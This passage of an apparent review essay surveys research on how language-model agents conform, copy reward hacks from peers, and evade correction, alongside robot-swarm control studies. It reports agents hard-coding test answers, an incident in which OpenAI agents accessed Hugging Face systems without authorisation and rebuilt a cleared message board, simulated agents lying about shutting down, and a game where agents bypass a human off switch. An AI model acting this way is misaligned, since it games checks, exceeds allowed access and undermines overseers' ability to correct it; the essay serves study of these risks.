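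Copies of one model share biases, so their agreement is already weak evidence. Conformity weakens it further because later agents partly repeat earlier ones. Measuring H and J before using a group, as De Nobili suggests, would show which problem is more serious.

### Conforming to a wrong answer

None of these games had a right answer, so the agents lost nothing by following the majority. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested models on questions that did have right answers. They adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology experiments, in which people often gave obviously wrong answers to simple visual questions after hearing a group do so. In one task, the model looks at a picture and decides which of two lines is as long as a reference line.

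Dolan reports that the models were right every time when they answered alone. When the prompt stated that a group of other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too. They were more likely to do so if the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports similar behaviour in an agent that decides for a group. The agent's accuracy fell as more agents argued for a wrong answer, and also when those agents were more capable or made longer arguments.

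Both studies test how one agent responds to a group, not whether a whole group would settle on a wrong answer and stay there. A honeybee scout that follows a dance still inspects the cavity before dancing for it, so the swarm has a chance to correct an early mistake. The models in the line test were also given the evidence, but the group's answer still led some of them to choose the wrong line.

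## How rule-breaking spreads from agent to agent

Agents that follow a group to a wrong answer may also follow it in breaking a rule. Most research on this concerns reward hacking, which means passing the check used to measure a task without doing the task. The robots whose flock split in two also scored well without doing what their designers wanted. Unlike those robots, language-model agents that share code can show each other how to do this.

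*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three events: an agent breaks a rule without having seen another agent do so, a second agent sees this and copies it, and either agent later notices that it is breaking the rule and stops. If agents seldom break rules on their own but readily copy others that do, tests of single agents will find few violations, even though one violation can spread through a group.

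### Tests that correct code fails

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures how often agents start cheating and how often they copy cheating by other agents. It covers 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and analysis in advance. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so the main figures describe one model.

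Each agent receives a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which is wrong. If the task were to add two numbers, the faulty test might require 2 and 3 to make 6. The instructions forbid changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and require an agent that cannot finish the task to stop and explain why. An honest agent therefore fails the faulty test or reports it. An agent that passes every test has almost certainly cheated, perhaps by adding a line that returns 6 for 2 and 3.

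This makes cheating easy to recognise. The rule is also in writing, so a group where cheating spreads has drifted from its intended goal in the strict sense, unlike the groups that settled on a letter. But an impossible task cannot show how often agents cheat on work they could do honestly. Many of the agents also received mixed signals, because they read that the system accepts whatever passes the visible tests. Some may have concluded that the people in charge really wanted them to pass.

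### From one cheat to many

In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds. After each round, a program added everyone's code to a shared record and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated, whereas agents working alone rarely did. Vaid attributes the difference to a sentence about what the system accepts, so having teammates was apparently not the cause.

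Once an accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. This figure is an association, because nobody controlled which agents saw a cheat. A problem that tempted one agent to cheat might have led its teammates to cheat without any copying. In other experiments, Vaid planted the same cheat in some agents' records and not in others', which makes those experiments equivalent to randomised trials. The table shows which figures are associations and which come from planted cheats.

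| Situation | Share that cheated | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, first round, empty record | 33% | Single rate |
| Teams, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% | Association |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat or an empty record | 70% or 32% | Assigned comparison |
| New problem, fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% or 32% | Assigned comparison |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% | Single rate |
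| Networks of 256, with or without a cheating neighbour | 44% or 2% | Association |

The third row is the best evidence that cheating carries over to new work. The agents solved a first problem, with or without a cheat in the record to copy, then a second one in the same conversation with no cheat to copy. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared. With 168 agents in each condition, a gap of seven points could be chance. The habit therefore seems to depend mainly on the conversation, and starting a new one may be enough to break it.

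Vaid also assigned the labels. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most also copied one labelled "rejected". The program rejects any solution that fails a visible test, including every honest one, so an agent that expects rejection either way has little reason to treat the label as a warning. Agents copied less when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. They also copied less when an honest agent gave a warning in the team chat, but this warning largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat.

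The 34% in the table comes from a test in which an AI reviewer judged the submissions instead of a fixed program. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet about a third of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat went on to cheat themselves. Vaid takes this as a sign that rejection offers only partial protection. But about the same share of agents cheated in the first round of the team experiment, when they had no cheat to copy, so the figure alone doesn't show that the rejected cheat spread.

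In the largest test, Vaid arranged 256 agents in a network and planted one cheater. In the clustered version, each agent saw only its six nearest neighbours, which is close to the local information of a classical swarm. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the rest, but some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so cheating near another cheater was not always copied. The results again depended on the problem, and on a second one no agent in the networks cheated at all.

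Vaid, who holds equity in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations of companies, concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. The comparisons with assigned records support this for gpt-5.6-luna on impossible tasks, but other models can behave very differently.

### A confession in the team chat

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes a similar test with seven models, which found a much smaller effect. Each of the 420 teams had three agents running the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Every agent had its own impossible coding task. In one task, a test expected 1900 to be a leap year, contrary to the rule in the instructions. Once all three agents had run their tests, the scripted member said it had cheated, said it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or said nothing.

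With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The confession raised this to 66.2%, while the honest report lowered it to 55.7%, so the good example had about twice the effect of the bad one. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0% | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
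| Kimi K3 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90% of their agents read the message. The message could not make GPT-5.6 Sol cheat more, because most of its agents had written the expected answer into their code before their first test run and none of them read the message. Peers could influence only the models whose behavior was not already fixed.

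The set-up also partly explains why these results differ from Vaid's. Agents in these teams read one sentence about a cheat on another agent's problem, while Vaid's agents saw working code for their own problem, often with a label showing that the system had accepted it.

Some agents repeated the excuse as well as the cheating. The teammate's confession included the words "Everyone does it", and 13.7% of the agents that cheated after reading it called cheating normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of the agents that cheated alongside a silent teammate. Many described cheating as a rule of their own team. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice", based on a single message from a teammate.

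### When a hack multiplies and when it dies out

When agents copy a cheat, it becomes common practice only if each instance leads to more than one other. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models in an environment that rewarded tricking the test program. They then gave code from these models as examples to agents without this training, always taking the code from other tasks or earlier interactions.

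Suppose that each agent sees k examples, drawn at random from work that passed the tests. Let a be the probability that it copies a hack when exactly one of the examples contains one, and s the probability that it passes when none of them does. While hacks are rare, their share of the passing work changes at each step by a factor of about

R = k × a / s

The hack spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose k = 5, a = 0.1 and 1% of the passing work contains a hack. About 5% of agents then see a hack and a tenth of those copy it, so 0.5% of all attempts contain one. On an easy task with s = 0.8, hacks make up about 0.6% of the next batch of passing work, so they are dying out. On a hard task with s = 0.2, they make up about 2.5%, so they are spreading. Agents are equally willing to cheat on both tasks, but fewer honest attempts pass on the hard one, so hacks make up a larger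 share of the passing work. Unlike in the conformity formula, a hack can spread without being in the majority.

Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents in which only the first had learned to hack. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but hacks persisted in several chains on tasks that a model could solve at most half the time. Among agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of hack became more common from step to step. Code comments justifying it also became more common and more persuasive.

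Models differed widely in how readily they copied. The table shows results with ten examples from one of the trained models. The second column covers only cases in which the agent's first attempt failed and it tried again after seeing the test results.

| Model | Hacked on first attempt | Hacked after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
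| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 appears almost unaffected by bad examples until an attempt fails, so a test that stops after the first attempt would miss much of the problem. The ranking also conflicts with that of Ozer and colleagues, in whose tests the Claude models were the honest ones and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated. The two studies tested different model versions and different kinds of cheating, so neither supports a general claim that one company's models resist bad examples better than another's.

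### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests, some of them impossible, gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents took part in the cheating, according to an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, described in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Agents in separate runs shared findings on an improvised message board, and some cited what others were doing as a reason to continue. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it".

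An agent that cites its peers may have intended to continue anyway. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, in which case it gave them an excuse more than a motive. Redwood Research thinks that some agents found it by accident. Research on teenagers who break the law with their friends faces the same difficulty, because people choose their friends. To avoid this problem, Ozer and colleagues assigned the peer in their experiment. They found a modest average effect, which is a reason for caution about how much the board changed the agents' behaviour.

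### Why the agents helped one another

Some of the agents worked on tasks for others, though this did nothing for their own tests. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a post about the incident, suggests that they had come to think of themselves as members of a group. It proposes a positive feedback loop in which an agent that others treat as part of a swarm begins to write like a member, and its messages encourage the agents that read them to do the same. Several agents used the word "swarm". Another reasoned "We should obey collective", hesitated, and was then apparently persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail its own test.

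A reader replied to the post with a simpler explanation, that the agents were exchanging favours. Training rewards agents for completing their own tasks, so an agent might help others in the hope that they will help it later. In reasoning that fits this explanation well, one agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a general method it could use. The post's author accepted that each explanation had some evidence and that they could both be true.

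It is hard to explain the agent's acceptance of its own failure as trading favours, since it would have had little use for a favour afterwards. A sense of belonging to a group may not explain it either. Companies train models to work as subagents under an orchestrator, and Redwood Research suggests that this could lead to a general habit of complying with peers and copying them. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that such training played an important role.

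A few lines of reasoning from so many agents cannot show whether they helped their peers in exchange for favours or from habit or loyalty. METR's team also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records. A better test would give agents requests from peers they could never meet again. Agents that were trading favours should then refuse, while the others should still help.

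### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons:

1. Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has, so it is more likely to recruit others.
2. Drift, which here means that members' goals change within the group: if agents occasionally pick up new goals, the ambitious ones give them more reason to seek influence, so those goals spread further.
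3. Selection: whatever breaks up such groups, whether monitoring or accident, leaves the ones with the most persistent goals.

The incident supports parts of this account. The agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck, which fits the first step. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again, which fits the third step. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) also interprets the reports as evidence of cultural evolution, because texts on the board carried information and goals from one evaluation to the next.

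Against the argument, Anderson reports that the agents' aim throughout was only to get the answers to their evaluation. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones after accounting for how hard their holders try to spread them. The third step has a further weakness, because a goal can persist without being ambitious. The board that came back, for example, served the same narrow aim as before.

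Selection can also favour agents that cheat even when it does not favour ambitious ones. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, an orchestrating model used four agents' past results to choose which one should do each task. One agent had learned to hack, and several models chose it more often than an honest version of it. They selected agents for passing tests, and the hacking agent could build a good record with little correct work.

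### Ideas designed to spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether goals can take over a group. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. The researchers evolved messages much as engineers evolve robot controllers, but used a language model to make the changes. The messages promoted causes from whale welfare to the supremacy of AI over people.

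In one setting, a single agent with such a message tried to win over five others working on a coding project. In the other, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it into its files. A virus can grow in such a network if each agent that has it meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on at one meeting. For a set of viruses that told agents to take some action, p was 55% when the message was in a file that the agent loaded into its own instructions, so two meetings would be enough. When the message was in an ordinary file, p was 17%, so six meetings would be needed.

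Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and several models resisted them completely. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. In a copy of a social network for agents, the researchers' method found no message that spread successfully by persuasion alone. The most effective defence was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It gave almost total immunity, even against messages evolved to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded the others to delete the message.

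The chains of meetings also bear on Anderson's second step, because the goals became milder in many of them. After several retellings, a message about the supremacy of AI became a suggestion to write some monitoring scripts while idle. A campaign for AI rights lost its demands, and agents kept only the custom of passing the message on. The weakened versions spread just as well as the originals, so selection in these chains did not favour ambitious goals. The messages that kept their content were mostly those that included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

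Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. Their agents had short sessions and mostly empty files, and a message that arises on its own in a working group might spread better than one written for a test. Anderson sees the results partly as a sign that realistic spread is hard to simulate. A mind virus has to draw an agent away from its task, whereas a reward hack helps the agent get the result the system accepts. That may be why a warning worked so much better against mind viruses than it did in Vaid's teams after a cheat had been accepted.

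### Simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by the company Emergence AI, has become the best-known example of agents corrupting one another. It placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, vote on new rules and die, and their instructions forbade theft, violence and arson. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed the four models. The researchers claim that agents changed their behaviour to match the agents around them. They call this "normative drift" and measured it as the share of an agent's actions that broke an explicit rule.

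| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Press coverage focused on the Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves but committed crimes in a town shared with other models. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, reports that they contributed to the crime there. They committed three offences in 8,168 actions, while two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences that the paper breaks down by agent. Grok agents changed the most, and in the opposite direction, offending about a tenth as often among other models as among themselves. That comparison is uneven, because the all-Grok town died out within four days and the mixed town had only three Grok agents.

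The figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers, and they make no causal claims about the models. Their measures are also imprecise. Desmarais gives a total of 352 for the mixed town, while the paper gives 237. A language model flagged 28 cases of possible deception in that town, but the researchers confirmed only 12 when they checked them against the records. The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed deception. Agents there told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed that they still had some.

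Emergence also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells help with building AI applications and the paper promotes its platform. In September 2026 it released a second simulation, with seven towns and staged shocks such as phishing attacks. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. This is closer to the failure in the line test than to copied crime, because the agents could do this just by believing what others told them, without wanting to break any rule.

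## Correcting a swarm without giving it a controller

A swarm that keeps working when members fail will also keep working when an operator removes them on purpose, so spare members make it harder to stop whether its goal is the intended one or a mistaken one. To stop a swarm of ten robots that needs seven for its task, the operator has to disable four. If the swarm has 40 robots and needs only five, the operator has to disable 36.

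Swarms that reassign work are even harder to stop this way. Under the response-threshold rule, other workers take up the task of a worker that an operator switched off, just as they would if it had died. Removing the shared traces may not be enough either. When OpenAI cleared its agents' improvised message board, the agents eventually rebuilt it.

Giving a few members better information can fail too, because feedback reinforces what the majority already does. In the naming game, some groups kept their agreed letter until agents that always used a different one outnumbered the rest.

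An operator can avoid both problems by replacing the local rule in every member at once, over the kind of global channel that Şahin permitted for loading programs. But a bad update or an attacker could reach every member through the same channel, which makes it a potential common cause of failure. The operator also needs to know which new rule will produce the right group behaviour.

Anderson describes a similar conflict in training language-model agents. Developers want agents that hostile agents cannot exploit, but training for this may tie them more closely to their current goals and make them less willing to accept correction.

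### Agents that wait alone but not together

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to oversee it, modify it and shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that a group of corrigible agents is not always corrigible as a group.

They started from a game for one agent that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. It is unsure how much its action is worth, and the human knows. Waiting gives the human a chance to block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes and may block a good one. Suppose the agent's belief about the value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let t measure how randomly the human chooses. The agent is willing to wait if and only if

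|μ| ≤ σ²/(2t)

An agent therefore waits when it is unsure and goes ahead when it is confident its action is good. If σ² and t are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

The version with two agents makes these assumptions:

- One human oversees both agents, knows the true values and sometimes chooses badly.
- The agents choose at the same moment and cannot communicate.
- Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be. Each knows what the other believes.
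- An agent that acts bypasses the human's off switch.

Let u1 and u2 be the values of the two actions taken separately, and f the value of both together. Suppose the second agent is going to act. If the first agent waits, the human can only choose between the second action alone, worth u2, and both actions, worth f. Subtracting u2 from each turns this into a choice between 0 and

z = f − u2

This is the single-agent game with u1, the value of the first agent's own action, replaced by z, the difference that agent makes to the group's result. If the agents' values add up, z equals u1 and the second agent's choice doesn't matter, so any number of agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. If the values don't add up, z can exceed the limit even when u1 doesn't.

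In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and the result is worth 0.4u1 + 0.6u2. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a variance of 1. Alone, each agent would wait, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. But if the second agent launches, z is 0.4u1 − 0.4u2, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit falls to 0.16, so the first agent launches too. If it waited, it would let the human run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money.

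The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking. The expected payoff is then −0.10 for the first agent and 0.10 for the second, although it would have been about 0.4 for each if both had waited.

More reliable oversight would help in this example. If t were 0.4 instead of 1, the formula would give limits high enough for each agent to wait even when the other launches. Separate budgets would also help because they would bring the values closer to a simple sum, but the firm would lose whatever it gained from planning the campaigns together.

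The result is a proof about a model, not an experiment with real agents, and communication could change it in either direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example in which two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Two outcomes are stable: both wait, with a payoff of 6 each, or both act, with a payoff of 3 each. In that case, a credible promise to wait might be enough to reach the better outcome. The proof also concerns agents that predict one another's choices, so it is more relevant to language-model agents, which can reason about what others will do, than to ants and simple robots, which do not make such predictions.

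### Steering from within

Instead of overruling a swarm, an operator can give a few members better information and let the others follow. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated groups whose members avoid, approach and align with their neighbours, much as boids do. A few informed members also have a preferred direction g. If d is the direction that the social rules alone would give, an informed member heads in the direction of

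d + w × g

where w sets how much weight it gives its own information. The other members do not know who is informed, or whether anyone is.

In a large group, a very small share of informed members was enough to steer accurately, and the necessary share fell as the group grew. In a group of 50 with five informed members, giving more weight (w) to the informed members' preferred direction made the group's heading more accurate but also made the group more likely to split. When informed members disagreed slightly, the group followed the average of their directions, so two operators sending slightly different corrections could move a swarm somewhere neither wanted. When they disagreed strongly, the group chose one direction, usually the one with more supporters, even when the split was six to five.

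People can lead others in much the same way. *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans* reports a test that Dyer and colleagues ran with a crowd of 200. When 2.5% of the crowd knew the target, 5% of the crowd reached it. When 5% knew, 89% reached it, and when 10% knew, everyone did. Dyer and colleagues called these findings anecdotal because they had tested only one crowd.

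*Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment. Groups of 7 to 10 people moved avatars around a virtual arena and had to gather on the largest of four sites without talking. When two members secretly knew which site was largest, the group succeeded in 98% of trials and never agreed on a wrong site. However, the other members could also see the sites, and everyone earned a reward only if the whole group chose correctly. A swarm already locked into a bad choice may be much less likely to follow a few informed members.

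*Guiding a robot flock via informed robots* describes a similar method that worked with both real and simulated robots. But the share of robots that must be informed depends heavily on the task and the local rule. *Controlling Robot Swarm Aggregation through a Minority of Informed Robots* (Sion, Reina and colleagues, 2022) set out to simplify an earlier design in which about 30% of a simulated swarm of 100 had to be informed for the robots to divide themselves between two sites in the desired proportions. *On self-organised aggregation dynamics in swarms of robots with informed robots* (2019) found that another model's parameters would require about 80% of the robots to be informed.

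The simplified design also shows how resilience can conflict with correction. In the earlier version, ordinary robots stopped at a site only if they detected informed robots there, so a swarm that lost all its informed robots would never gather. Sion and colleagues let ordinary robots stop at either site. Every two seconds, a robot leaves with probability

0.5 × e^(−2.25n)

where n is the number of robots resting nearby. This is 50% for a robot on its own, about 5% with one neighbour and 0.6% with two. The robots can now gather without any informed members, which makes the swarm more robust, but no one is then steering it to the right site. The earlier swarm would have done nothing, which is better if gathering in the wrong place is dangerous.

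An informed minority is also hard to distinguish from a stubborn one, and followers that cannot tell them apart will follow a broken or hostile robot with a strong preference as readily as an informed one. *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, by Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, argues that uninformed members can help the majority prevail, and so do not always make a group easier to manipulate. This effect protects a group against a small hostile faction, but it could also block a small faction that has the right correction.

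### Different members and checked records

Designers can also build a swarm from members that behave differently from one another, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. Sion and colleagues cite a simulation by Kengyel and colleagues in which each robot followed one of four behaviours based on honeybees, and the mixed swarm gathered better than a uniform one. For language-model agents, Anderson recommends running monitors on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitors.

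However, specialised members are less able to replace one another. If ten robots each work with probability 0.9 and the task needs any seven, the swarm's reliability is about 0.987. If eight are workers and two are monitors, and the task needs six workers and one monitor, the reliability falls to about 0.952, even though the task still needs seven robots.

Another remedy is to control what agents can learn from a shared record. Entries can count for less as they age, just as scent fades by evaporating and messages fade in Waggle. This works only if agents stop renewing the old entries. If they repeat a mistaken practice every day, its entry stays recent. Fading can also erase a warning that is important but rare.

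Designers can also require that work be checked before the swarm accepts it. *Artificial organisations* proposes that groups of AI agents cope with unreliable members as human institutions do, through separate roles and adversarial review. In its document-writing system, one agent drafts the text and another checks that evidence supports the factual claims. Vaid's experiments suggest that such a system should hide rejected work from its agents, because agents often copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". But a checker can also block good work, and if all work has to pass through one checker, that checker becomes a single point of failure.

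### Proving what a swarm will do

Correcting a swarm would be less urgent if designers could show in advance that it would behave as intended. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots in safety-critical work. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of the system has a stated property. One common method is model checking, in which a program examines every state the model can reach. Their survey includes several swarm models, including one of foraging robots in which three robots have to carry each object.

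The number of possible states grows quickly with the size of the swarm. If each robot can be in one of ten states, ten robots have 10 billion combinations and 20 robots have 10^20. When the robots are identical, a model can record only how many are in each state, which reduces the total to about 10 million for 20 robots but still leaves about 4 trillion for 100. Such a model also leaves out where the robots are and which of them can communicate, although local interactions depend on both.

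A proof covers only the model and the property that someone has written down. For example, proving that every robot stays close to its neighbours might not have ruled out the flock's split into two groups. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware and the environment that may not hold outside the laboratory.

A checklist takes less work than a model and can cover risks that the model leaves out. In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) proposed ten questions that engineers should be able to answer satisfactorily before they use a swarm in the real world. They hoped the questions would help engineers find risks to the public, the environment and the robots themselves early enough to design around them. They thought this was particularly necessary because the benefits of swarms come from self-organisation, which engineers rarely use. They called the list preliminary.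 It can prompt engineers to look for problems, but they still need tests or proofs to check their answers.

### Leaders that robots choose and replace

A swarm can have leaders without depending permanently on any of them. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes a swarm in which every robot runs the same program and carries a map of its target formation. Each robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other, and if they agree, they merge under one brain.

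In the resulting hierarchy, each robot communicates only with those directly above and below it. They pass sensor data up to the brain and instructions down from it. Robots can still react to local conditions, for example by steering around an obstacle while the group keeps to its route. If a robot fails, another takes its place, and if the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over. Groups can also split and merge, as in a test where one group sent a rescue party to find a missing robot.

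To test heavy losses, Zhu and colleagues simulated 65 robots crossing a passage. Each robot, including the brain, had a one-third or two-thirds chance of failing permanently. At the higher rate, about 43 would fail on average. In all 100 trials, the working robots reorganised and returned to a low position error, except for any that were stuck. When the whole swarm lost vision or communication for up to 30 seconds, it recovered and left behind at most three robots.

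Tests with real robots were smaller, using at most 12. In five trials with permanent losses, the group continued its mission as long as at least one flying and one ground robot still worked. But when a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy lost contact with the group.

Larger swarms also failed more often to form a single hierarchy within the time limit. In simulation, every trial with up to 125 robots succeeded. About 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots failed, as did about 20% of trials with more than 220.

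These tests covered robots that shut down or temporarily lost a function, but not a brain that kept giving wrong instructions. Such a brain could mislead the whole group, because the other robots are designed to follow it. Removing it might not help, since its replacement pursues the same mission. The hierarchy gives an operator one place to send a correction, but the robots worked without a remote control station, so the tests do not show how well that would work.

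### Language models as designers, operators and supervisors

*How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) proposes two uses for foundation models, which are large neural networks that can process text and often images. As a designer, a model would turn a description of the desired group behaviour into code for each robot. As an operator, a model on board each robot would read the robot's sensor data and messages and choose its actions.

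A designer model still has to find a local rule that produces the right group behaviour. Strobel and colleagues suggest checking the code for errors and security flaws, running the swarm in simulation and using a model that can interpret video to look for unwanted behaviour. The designer model would then revise the code. This would automate the trial and error that Reynolds did by hand, but engineers would still have to describe what they want and choose how to judge the result.

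People can inspect code that the model writes before a mission. Letting it write new code during the mission helps the swarm respond to events nobody foresaw, but people cannot check that code before it runs. One proposed compromise is to use templates that people approve in advance, with a few settings that the swarm can change.

Operator models could also make a swarm easier to question and audit, because people can read messages in ordinary language. But Anderson warns that training agents to communicate with few words could make their messages harder to interpret. If every robot used the same model, they would all share its errors. The proposal is a viewpoint article and does not test whether operator models make swarms easier to correct.

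Experimental evidence supports a different arrangement, in which a supervising agent watches other language-model agents while they work. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) use "goal drift" for cases where an agent pursues a temporary subgoal at the expense of the overall task. In one example, an agent assigned to verify answers kept rejecting good ones, which forced the others to revise their work repeatedly.

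The supervisor first quickly estimates how much an intervention could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, the supervisor usually reasons at greater length and writes an instruction. To train it, the researchers restarted tasks from the same point with different interventions and with none, then compared the results. The agents doing the work did not change.

In a team with five assigned roles, an untrained supervisor made performance worse, while a trained one improved it by 5.34 points. On tasks with a single agent, training the supervisor raised the gain from 1.84 to 6.66 points, and it intervened less than once per task on average. These scores measure success on search tasks, not whether the supervisor could stop agents from colluding or breaking rules. The team was also not a swarm, and the supervisor was a central component that could see the overall goal and the progress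 of the work.

### Whether to keep a centre

The main argument for a central controller is accountability. Someone has to decide what the group should do when its members' orders conflict, notice when the result is wrong and have the authority to stop it. If a swarm causes harm even though every member followed its own rule correctly, it can be hard to say who should have prevented it. A central controller also makes the group easier to design.

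The objection is that every member then depends on the centre. If it fails, the group may stop, and an attacker who captures it controls every member. It can also become a bottleneck as the group grows. Zhu and colleagues consider bottlenecks and single points of failure unavoidable in strictly centralised systems. Using temporary leaders reduces these risks but leaves open who is responsible for the goal each new leader inherits.

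A centre could instead set the goal and keep the power to stop the swarm, while the members coordinate the work themselves. Designers would then have to decide what members do when they lose contact with the centre. An operator may be unable to stop members that carry on, but if members are designed to stop, a broken link can end a useful mission.

With several independent links, the swarm would lose less reliability under the second choice. Suppose the swarm with a reliability of 0.987 may work only while it receives permission from outside, and each link works 90% of the time. A single link would limit the swarm's reliability to below 0.9, as an equally unreliable controller would. With three links, any of which can give permission, the reliability is about 0.986, but an attacker who captures one link can keep the swarm running. If two of the three must agree, one captured link is not enough,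 and the reliability is about 0.96. The members also need a safe way to stop, since a drone that switches off in flight will fall.
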